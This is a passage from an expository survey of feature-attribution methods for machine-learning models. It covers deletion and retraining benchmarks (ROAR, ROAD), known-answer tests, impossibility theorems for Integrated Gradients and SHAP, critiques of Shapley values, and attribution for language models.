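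| Ranking | Nothing deleted | One deleted | Two deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: address, account, guarantor | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley: account, guarantor, address | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Occlusion wins a test that stops after one feature, and the Shapley ranking wins a test that stops after two.

A more serious problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. Their network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the first network rather than from the loss of information needed to classify them.

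### Retraining, and what the mask gives away

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested, then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then train networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. If accuracy falls faster than it does after random deletion, the method has found pixels that carry information the remaining pixels lack.

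Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 4 useful features out of 16 to show why retraining helps. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with all the useless ones first, and deleted them in that order. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started deleting the useful features.

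On three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion. Averaging 15 noisy gradients, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random. This is a surprisingly large improvement for such a small change, and the test itself may partly explain it.

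ROAR measures how well a new network performs on the pixels that remain. If an attribution marks scattered pixels, the new network can work out their colours from neighbouring pixels, but if it marks a whole smooth patch, the neighbours are deleted too. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when they tested their information bottleneck method on small colour photographs. Deleting up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a Shapley approximation based on DeepLIFT) didn't lower accuracy. Accuracy did fall with the bottleneck method, and slightly faster with Grad-CAM and an optimised mask, which both give smoother maps. Blurring the bottleneck maps closed the gap with those two methods. Blurring adds no information about the model, so ROAR seems to favour smoothness itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent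 bias of this kind.

Retraining has another flaw, which is that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the label. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so deletion leaves a blank on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can then classify every picture correctly from the position of the blank, and ROAR gives a perfect attribution the worst possible score.

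This is the leakage that let L2X name the wrong hallway switch, now in the test instead of the method. Rong and colleagues break down the information that the altered image x′ carries about the class C, where M is the mask that records which pixels are missing:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the remaining pixels carry 0 bits and the mask carries 1. If the blanks are visible, the mask adds nothing to the altered image, and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hides the blanks perfectly, the mask would add 1 bit, and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, the correct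 result.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill in the removed pixels in a way that makes the mask hard to recognise. They found that the results then depended much less on whether the test deletes the most or the least important pixels first. Retraining then made little difference, so their test, ROAD, skips it, which cuts computation by up to 99%. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD is also biased towards blurry maps.

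### Tests with a built-in answer

Researchers who create the data or the model can know in advance which features an attribution should find, but they define the right answer in different ways.

For Wilming and colleagues, a right feature is one that has a statistical association with the label. They generated images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. Every pixel also had random noise. The upper right corner is therefore a suppressor, like Carla's breakfast. They created 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers, and graded each map by the chance that a randomly chosen right pixel outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. (The name of this measure is AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking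 gives 1.)

With a strong signal, the covariance method Pattern and three related methods scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. Shapley values and relevance propagation fell in between. Permutation importance and relevance propagation assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which has no signal, than to the lower left, which has only signal. Among the methods that explain single images, those that scored best produced nearly the same map for one image as for the whole dataset, so they seem to have described the data more than the individual prediction.

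Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, takes the answer from the formula that generated the labels. The three artificial tables had 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the label. A feature's correct score was the formula's slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Katakam's own method changes gradient times input in one respect:

scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − averageⱼ) × (gM)ⱼ

Here g is the gradient at the input, and the matrix M summarises the gradients at all training examples. Multiplying by M strengthens the directions in which the model's output often changes and removes those in which it rarely does. The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct scores.

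| Method | Linear formula | Non-linear formula | Formula with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

AGOP-IxG also gave the least credit to the useless features, 24% on the non-linear task against 41% for SHAP. But the test checks each method against the formula, while the methods explain the network. On the two harder tasks, the network got every training example right but only about 85% of new ones, so it had memorised labels that random noise had changed. It may well have used the useless features to do so, in which case a method would score worse for describing the network faithfully and better for removing its peculiarities. The test also favours AGOP-IxG because the correct scores are slopes multiplied by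 distances, the same kind of quantity that AGOP-IxG computes. In a ROAR test on two real datasets, where neither advantage applies, all five methods scored within 0.01 of each other.

Building a model by hand is a safer way to know what it uses. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph neural networks, which pass messages between bonded atoms, so that each network detects one chemical group in a molecule. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. The atoms in the group are the correct answer, and explanations are again scored by AUROC.

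Each network came in two versions with different last steps. Both first compute a number p for each atom, which is positive only if the group is present there. One version outputs the largest p. For a molecule with one candidate atom, the other version outputs

1 − ReLU(1 − p)

This is the saturation example from Integrated Gradients, and in molecules that contain the group, the output is on the flat part.

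| Method | Output is the largest p | Output saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SubgraphX (searches for an important subgraph) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| PGExplainer | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Both versions make the same decisions, but gradient explanations are nearly perfect for one and useless for the other. Integrated Gradients does slightly worse on the first version because, when a molecule contains the group twice, taking the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy.

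GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for a small subgraph that shares as much information as possible with the prediction, but their poor scores here don't show that information-theoretic methods fail in general. PGExplainer scores a bond using the last-layer activations of the atoms at its ends, and in these hand-built networks many of those activations are zero whether or not the atom belongs to the group. PGExplainer still scored 1.00 for one of the 14 groups.

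Integrated Gradients also has weaknesses here. For one group, it ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15% of molecules, even with the saturating output. Matuszek and colleagues then took another network, on which Integrated Gradients had ranked the atoms perfectly, and rebuilt it with extra layers that pass redundant messages. The predictions for real molecules stayed the same, but only 7.6% of the rankings were still perfect. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the two networks agree on real molecules but not on the faded ones along the path from the baseline. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods overall, since networks trained in the ordinary way may not have these faults, or may have others.

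*Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations of trained networks. It starts with an image of random noise and uses an optimiser to create two patches. The first raises the score for one class. The second, called the "null" patch, raises the score for a different class but leaves the first class's score unchanged, so an explanation of the first class should ignore it. On a scale where 0 means no credit for the null patch, an optimised mask scored 0.05, Grad-CAM 0.14, the information bottleneck 0.21, Integrated Gradients 0.53, the plain gradient 0.84 and DeepSHAP 1.03.

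This is a good result for the information family, but the test favours methods that remove parts of the input. The optimiser ensures only that removing the whole null patch makes no difference. Small changes to the patch may still affect the output, and a gradient that reflects this effect is correct. The ranking also reversed in another experiment with two patches, either of which was enough for the prediction. The optimised mask usually highlighted only one of them, as it did with Ben's account and guarantor.

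Tests on photographs often check where the attribution falls instead. The grid pointing game combines four pictures of different classes into one image and measures how much of the attribution for a class falls on the picture of that class. However, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that the whole grid can influence the model's score for a class, so attribution to another picture is not necessarily a mistake. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced a stricter version, DiFull, which passes each picture through the network separately and gives each its own classifier. The other three pictures can't affect the class score in this version, so any attribution to them is an error.

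The gradient and occlusion are certain to pass, because changing a disconnected pixel changes nothing. Grad-CAM can fail because it averages the gradients over the whole layer and uses that average to weight the activations everywhere, including in the disconnected pictures. But DiFull doesn't test whether a method has found the right pixels within the correct picture. A less strict version, DiPart, leaves some connections between the pictures in place, which is closer to how the networks normally work.

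The scoring rule can also favour one family of methods. In the ordinary pointing game, a method scores a hit if any of its highest-scoring pixels lies on the object. LIME and KernelSHAP give every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so hundreds of pixels often tie for the highest score, and any of them can produce a hit. A gradient map usually has only one such pixel. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that testing a single pixel drawn at random from those tied for first removed most of LIME and KernelSHAP's advantage.

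### How the answer key picks the winner

Carla's diabetes test can show how much depends on the definition of a right answer. Add a third feature, shoe size, which is unrelated to diabetes and which the model ignores. Ignoring signs, the gradient gives the reading, breakfast and shoe size scores of 1, 1 and 0. Pattern gives them ¼, 0 and 0. Counting ties as half, their AUROC grades are:

| What counts as right | Right features | Gradient | Pattern |
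|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the diagnosis | Reading | 0.75 | 1 |
| Use by the model | Reading, breakfast | 1 | 0.75 |

The scores are the same in both rows, and only the features counted as correct have changed. A similar change would affect the results in the benchmark of Wilming and colleagues. If the upper right corner counted as correct, the gradient, LIME and permutation importance would do better because they assign it importance, and Pattern would do worse because it does not.

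The two answer keys agree when there are no suppressors and the model has learned to use exactly the features associated with the label. Hand-built models are the cleanest way to test whether a method finds the features a model uses. By that standard, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values perform best in WOMBAT, but Khakzar and colleagues show that this does not hold for every image network.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about information-theoretic and causal methods. Krishna and colleagues compared only gradient and perturbation methods. The patch test included the information bottleneck, but none of the known-answer tests above included SAGE, L2X, MCIR, causal Shapley values, DAG-SHAP or FADO. Researchers could use a hand-built network to settle a causal claim about the model's output, but none of these tests has a known answer for how a real intervention would affect a patient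 or borrower.

### A cue that nobody suspects

People who use explanations to look for faults in a model usually don't know the right answer in advance, as the examiners in all these tests do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a false clue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the clue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For comparison, they also trained normal models that ignored the clue.

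They then scored the visual similarity of the maps from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarities of 0.65 for the gradient, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But the normal model's maps also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.56, 0.46 and 0.61. For dogs, the gradient's similarity was higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). Someone examining only one model would therefore have trouble telling whether it was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

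An untagged X-ray can't show a highlighted tag, so a user who doesn't suspect the tag may never see a warning. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the participants knew about the possible false clues and the others didn't. These are the median ratings for the faulty models:

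| What participants saw | Didn't know about the clues | Knew about the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but even when they knew what to look for, only the concept scores from TCAV led them to reject it. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user chooses, so the user must already suspect a problem to test for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown clues.

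LIME exposed a shortcut in the newsgroup classifier, but the words the classifier relied on were visible in the post that Ribeiro and colleagues were reading, and "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism. For visible clues in images, Adebayo and colleagues advise users to explain the model's predictions on images that contain the suspected clue, using the class that the clue points to.

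## What do the impossibility results rule out?

Researchers have proved that some failures of attribution methods can't be fixed in a later version. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who sees only the scores for one input and wants to know how the model behaves nearby, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to small changes in that feature at all. They prove that scores from Integrated Gradients or SHAP can't guarantee better answers than random guessing unless the person knows something else about the model.

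### Two banks with the same score

Suppose two banks score people only on income. Bank A gives 3 points per thousand dollars. Bank B gives 4 points per thousand dollars up to $35,000, then subtracts 4 points for each additional thousand.

| Income (thousands) | 0 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points at bank A | 0 | 105 | 120 | 135 |
| Points at bank B | 0 | 140 | 120 | 100 |

Ana earns 40 thousand, so she gets 120 points at either bank. With a baseline of zero income, any complete method must give her income a score of 120 at both, because income is the only feature. But a raise would help her at bank A and hurt her at bank B.

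If Ana guesses from the score whether a raise would help, and guesses "yes" for a score of 120 with probability p, she is right with probability p at bank A and 1 − p at bank B. These probabilities add up to 1, so no rule for guessing from the score can beat a coin toss at both banks.

The reverse also happens. Bank C agrees with bank A on incomes from 35 to 45 thousand, but it gives 220 points to people with no income and fewer as income rises to 35 thousand. Ana's income scores 120 − 220 = −100 at bank C, although a small raise has the same effect as at bank A. We can produce any score by redrawing the curve far from Ana's income. This also works when the baseline is an average over many applicants.

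The theorem extends this argument to models with many features. Choose an input x, a feature j, a distance δ and two different ways the output could behave as feature j moves up or down by at most δ. For any rule that uses the attribution to decide between them,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. A coin toss also reaches 1. The theorem needs four conditions:

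- The method is complete, with scores that add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The baseline includes values of feature j that are more than δ away from x. One such training example is enough.
- The model could be any function that behaves in the chosen way near x and consists of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs can produce such functions, but linear models can't.

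The score of 120 is still correct under the theorem, because Ana's income did add 120 points at both banks compared with having no income. The mistake is to treat the score as a forecast of what a raise would do.

### How often does this happen?

A guarantee that covers every possible model is a demanding standard, and banks may rarely build models like bank B's. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case. They took simple models such as f = ax² − x, drew a from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope. For baselines that average zero and are spread widely enough, the signs disagree at least a quarter of the time. For example, if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

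They also tested neural networks trained on datasets including a table of wines and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. To find the true behaviour, they made 20 copies of an example, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range, and ran the network on each copy. The recourse task was to tell whether the output was higher on average after raising the feature than after lowering it. The spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They tried 40 cut-offs for turning scores into answers.

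On recourse, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing on both datasets, according to the published curves. On spurious features, they again did no better than guessing for wine. For CIFAR-10, they traded false alarms against misses somewhat better than guessing, but were no more accurate than always answering "not sensitive", which is right about 80% of the time. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on images.

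In the recourse test, a high score counted as advice to raise the feature, which can be wrong even for a linear model. Ana's income scored −30 relative to the average applicant at her original bank, although a raise would help her. Dividing −30 by her distance from the average, −10, gives the correct slope of 3. The theorem implies that no such correction can be reliable for every neural network, but the experiments didn't test one. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of reading the scores, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no useful information about ordinary networks.

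### Which methods escape the theorem?

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The gradient also distinguishes the two banks, since it is 3 at bank A and −4 at bank B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient correctly detects whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model, although their formal statement uses one distance for all models. The gradient can therefore be wrong about changes of a fixed size. Suppose a fourth bank gives 3 points per thousand up to 41 thousand and takes away 10 points for each thousand after that. Ana's gradient is 3, as at bank A, but a raise of 5 thousand would lower her score from 120 to 83.

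Occlusion isn't complete either, but when only one feature matters, it gives that feature the whole difference from the baseline. It gives income a score of 120 at both bank A and bank B, so the same counterexample applies to it.

Shapley values with conditional filling are complete, but they aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated, because one feature can get credit for another's function. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for these Shapley values, with a different proof. The existing theorem covers the case where features are independent.

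Many information-theoretic and optimised-mask methods are not linear, but this doesn't help Ana. A search for the most damaging deletion would remove her income at both banks, because that lowers either score from 120 to 0. Mutual information has no sign, so it is the same for bank A as for a bank that subtracts 3 points per thousand.

Switching between methods that satisfy the usual axioms is unlikely to help much, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that these axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Deng and colleagues nevertheless recommend Shapley values, partly because these satisfy all the major principles of faithfulness, including completeness. They also warn that such a principle can rule a method out but is not sufficient to show that a method is faithful. Bilodeau's theorem supports the warning more than the recommendation, because completeness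 ties the scores to the baseline, which may be far from the inputs a person is asking about.

### Running the model instead

Ana can tell bank A from bank B without any attribution if someone enters an income of 41 thousand and checks whether the score is 123 or 116. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once we define the question precisely, we can answer it directly by running the model repeatedly.

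Suppose that a feature and the output are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the output never changes by more than the feature does. Can raising the feature by up to 0.05 change the output by 0.01 or more? Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values in that range and answering "yes" if any of them changes the output. A model that ignores the feature never causes a false alarm. Their formula for the chance of detecting a real effect is

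1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε = 0.01 is the size of the effect, δ = 0.05 is the largest change to the feature, and L = 1 is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With five runs, this gives 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

The formula overestimates the chance of finding the effect when the effect peaks at the edge of the range, because only values on one side of the peak are sure to reveal it. Five runs then guarantee only a 67% chance of finding it. Evenly spaced values work better. If we try increases of 0.008, 0.025 and 0.042, every point in the range is less than 0.01 from one of them. An effect of 0.01 can't fall to zero over such a short distance, so three runs, plus one on the original input, settle the question with certainty.

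The number of runs needed for direct testing grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing three values for each of ten watermark pixels, in every combination, takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, or about 16 hours at one second per run. If the output can change ten times as fast, we need 26 values per pixel and about 140 trillion runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no way of choosing the runs avoids this growth. We also have to know how fast the output can change. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few named features, but not for searching all the pixels of an image.

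### Useful advice or stable advice?

People with similar inputs might expect similar advice on how to improve their results. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that this can be incompatible with giving everyone advice that works. They call an attribution "recourse sensitive" if it points towards a change that is within the person's reach and improves the result enough, whenever such a change exists. They call it "robust" if it is continuous, so that it doesn't jump when the input changes slightly.

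Their example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. Let x be the brightness of the person minus the brightness of the background, and let the picture's score be f = x². Suppose a user needs to raise the score by 1 and can change x by at most 2. Only increasing x works if x is above 0.75, and only decreasing it works if x is below −0.75. Between those values, either change works.

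The advice must therefore be negative at x = −1 and positive at x = 1. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. A score of zero means changing nothing, although two changes would work. SmoothGrad has this problem at x = 0, where its score is 0. When Fokkema and colleagues tried a picture with hardly any contrast, none of the maps from the gradient methods, LIME or SHAP showed the user what to change.

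Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would get the desired decision, provide recourse whenever it is possible, but a small change in the input can change the explanation abruptly. Fokkema and colleagues think that providing recourse should take priority over stability. They also suggest offering several options at once ("lighten the person or darken them"), since a set of options can change gradually even when the single best option changes suddenly.

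Their impossibility result doesn't apply when the inputs that get the desired decision form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The nearest such input then changes continuously as the starting input changes. Ana's bank meets this condition, because a straight line separates approval from refusal when income is plotted against debt. This conflict seems less serious than Bilodeau's theorem, because two people on either side of a jump may both get advice that works. Bilodeau's construction works at any input, not only near a point where the best direction switches.

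*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that in a dataset of 5,842 people, between 22% and 53% of those a model refused could do nothing to change the prediction. Only 25% to 41% could change it by altering a single feature. For the rest, an explanation that highlights features may suggest a remedy that doesn't exist. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) adds that when the causal graph is uncertain, there may be no action that works under every plausible graph. For example, job training might raise Ana's score only if it raises her income.

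Retraining causes another kind of instability. If a table lists income in both dollars and euros, a retrained model may be just as accurate as the old one but rely on the other column, so a ranking that is faithful to the model has to change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear like this. A ranking is "complete" here if it always puts one column above the other instead of calling them tied. Averaging over many models and accepting ties is often more honest for a claim about the data, but it doesn't describe the one model that a bank uses.

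### Credit for irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

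One of their examples works like a bank that checks salary for employees and business profits for everyone else. The bank refuses an employee who has a low salary and a profitable side business. Employment and salary together guarantee the refusal and form the only minimal sufficient set, so the profits are irrelevant. But if all combinations of the three yes-or-no features are equally likely, the Shapley values are −¼ for employment, −⅜ for salary and +⅛ for profits.

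The profits get credit because Shapley values average over orders in which the features become known. Someone who learns about the profits before learning that the applicant is an employee will think approval more likely. Once the known features are sufficient for the prediction, learning another adds nothing, so all the credit comes from orders in which the profits become known before that point.

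The opposite error also occurs. If the applicant also has a high salary, the bank approves. Employment and salary together guarantee approval, and so do salary and profits. Employment is now relevant, but its Shapley value is 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

Both errors can affect the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function with four features where, at the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the irrelevant third feature has a Shapley value of 1/12 and the relevant fourth has 0. The paper proves that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the problem. The proof doesn't establish how common they are among trained models, but *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) found them in practical decision trees and decision diagrams.

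Deng and colleagues' defence of Shapley values, that they satisfy the accepted principles, doesn't answer the examples. But Huang and Marques-Silva's conclusion that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining predictions is too sweeping, because Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. Shapley values divide the gap between the average output and this applicant's output, and the side business does change the expected output as features are fixed one at a time. Logical relevance concerns which features guarantee the decision. An applicant deciding what to change needs to know about logical relevance, and should not take a Shapley value of ⅛ as a sign that the profits mattered to the bank, or a value of 0 as a sign that employment didn't.

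Logical relevance also has a weakness, because it ignores how often a feature matters. A feature that matters in one combination out of a million counts as relevant, even if that combination never occurs in real data. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest scoring features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight for smaller sets. Irrelevant features then always get 0, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

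## How well do these methods explain language models?

Ana's bank turns a short form into one number. A language model turns a text, the prompt, into another text, one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the token it picks joins the input for the next step. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

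Attribution methods explain a single number f(x), but a language model produces many candidates, such as the probability of the seventh token or of the whole answer. It is also unclear whether the tokens the model has already written count as features.

A token's embedding can contain thousands of numbers, and the gradient has a slope for each one, so researchers have to combine the slopes into one score per token. They can multiply each slope by its input value and add up the products, which gives a score that can be positive or negative. Or they can take the square root of the sum of the squared products, which is never negative. If a token had only two embedding numbers, with products of 3 and −3, the first rule would give it a score of 0 and the second about 4.2. Two papers can therefore use the same name for a method and rank the tokens differently.

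### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a token's score means nothing definite until the researcher has specified five things:

- the quantity to explain, such as a log-probability
- what stays fixed
- the output in question, which may be one token or a whole answer
- how the model generates text
- which features can receive credit

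Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but a translator would probably want the second.

The words that best predict a model's next token may not be the source of an error in its output. If a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, for example, an attribution method might give most of the credit to the summary's own earlier words, even if a misleading sentence in the document led to the error. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the document played no part.

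Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. The baseline was all-zero embeddings. The tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution (ignoring signs), the question 25%, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, and much of that went to the marker that opens the text. Language models often direct a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

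The 29% is an average over short answers. A model that writes several pages before its conclusion has far more of its own text to draw on, so its share could well be larger.

Nguyen then held the model's own tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, which also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, just over half of their top five tokens.

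The plain gradient would not have this problem, because a prompt token's gradient is the same whether or not the answer's tokens count as features. Integrated Gradients gives different rankings because it follows a different path in each case. If the answer's tokens count as features, they move from the baseline to their actual values together with the prompt, and otherwise they keep their actual values along the whole path.

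The choice of quantity matters as well. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Rankings based on a token's logit and on its log-probability had a correlation of 0.57. For the probability and the log-probability it was only 0.47, which is odd, since one always rises with the other. At any single input their gradients also agree up to a constant factor:

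∇P = P × ∇log P

The factor P is the same for every input token, so the plain gradients of the probability and the log-probability would rank the tokens in the same order. But P changes along the path that Integrated Gradients uses, so applying the method to the probability, rather than the log-probability, gives most weight to the part of the path where the output token is already likely.

Completeness also fails for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. As the embeddings grow from zero to their real values, the router switches experts, and the output can jump. If a model outputs 0 with one expert and 1 with another, and switches halfway along the path, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Integrated Gradients then attributes nothing to any token, even though the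 output has risen by 1.

With 200 steps, the sum of the scores in Nguyen's experiment differed from the true change in output by a median of 47%. Freezing the routing, so that the router kept the experts it had chosen for the real input, reduced the gap to 17%. Adding steps steadily reduced the gap with frozen routing, but without it the gap rose from 56% at 20 steps to 121% at 50 before falling to 47% at 200. The usual advice to add steps until the scores sum to the change in output may therefore never work without frozen routing.

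The rankings were still useful. For 91% of the output tokens, deleting tokens in order of their scores hurt the prediction more than deleting them in random order. The size of the completeness gap was a poor guide to which rankings were good. Nguyen also points out that Bilodeau's impossibility theorem assumes completeness and so doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on this model. That seems to be a technicality, because the method loses completeness by overlooking jumps in the output, which is no reason to trust its scores as forecasts.

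### Does Integrated Gradients work on text?

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined the gradients along the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the real input. Near the baseline, all the embeddings are almost zero, and the input resembles no text the model has processed. The gradients there were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, because of the attention sink. Halfway along, they were often largest for words like "and". In one example, where LLaMA-3.2 predicted that a person was "liberal", the plain gradient pointed to "Columbia", while Integrated Gradients spread much of the credit over the opening words.

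In that example, the plain gradient's answer is more plausible, but that doesn't make it more faithful. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test on 1,000 story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the full context (the LAMBADA dataset) and 1,000 translations from German. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table gives the combined result without its minus sign, so higher is better. The Fisher Scope is one of their own methods.

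| Model | Stories: Integrated Gradients | Stories: gradient times input | Stories: Fisher Scope | Translation: Integrated Gradients | Translation: gradient times input | Translation: Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
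| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Every method did better than random deletion, which scored between 0.18 and 0.42, so they all found tokens that mattered. Integrated Gradients takes about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient, but it clearly beat gradient times input only once, on translation with Gemma-3 4B. The two methods tied on the Qwen models, and Integrated Gradients did far worse on two other models.

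Even that win looks doubtful, because the test favored Integrated Gradients by replacing tokens with zeros, which the method also uses as its baseline. When Liu and colleagues instead used padding tokens, which models see during training, Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 on that task, against 0.43 for gradient times input and 0.46 for the Fisher Scope. With padding, all the methods also scored within 0.03 of each other on Gemma-3 1B. The choice of replacement determined how much the methods' scores differed, and sometimes which method scored highest.

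### Explaining a whole distribution

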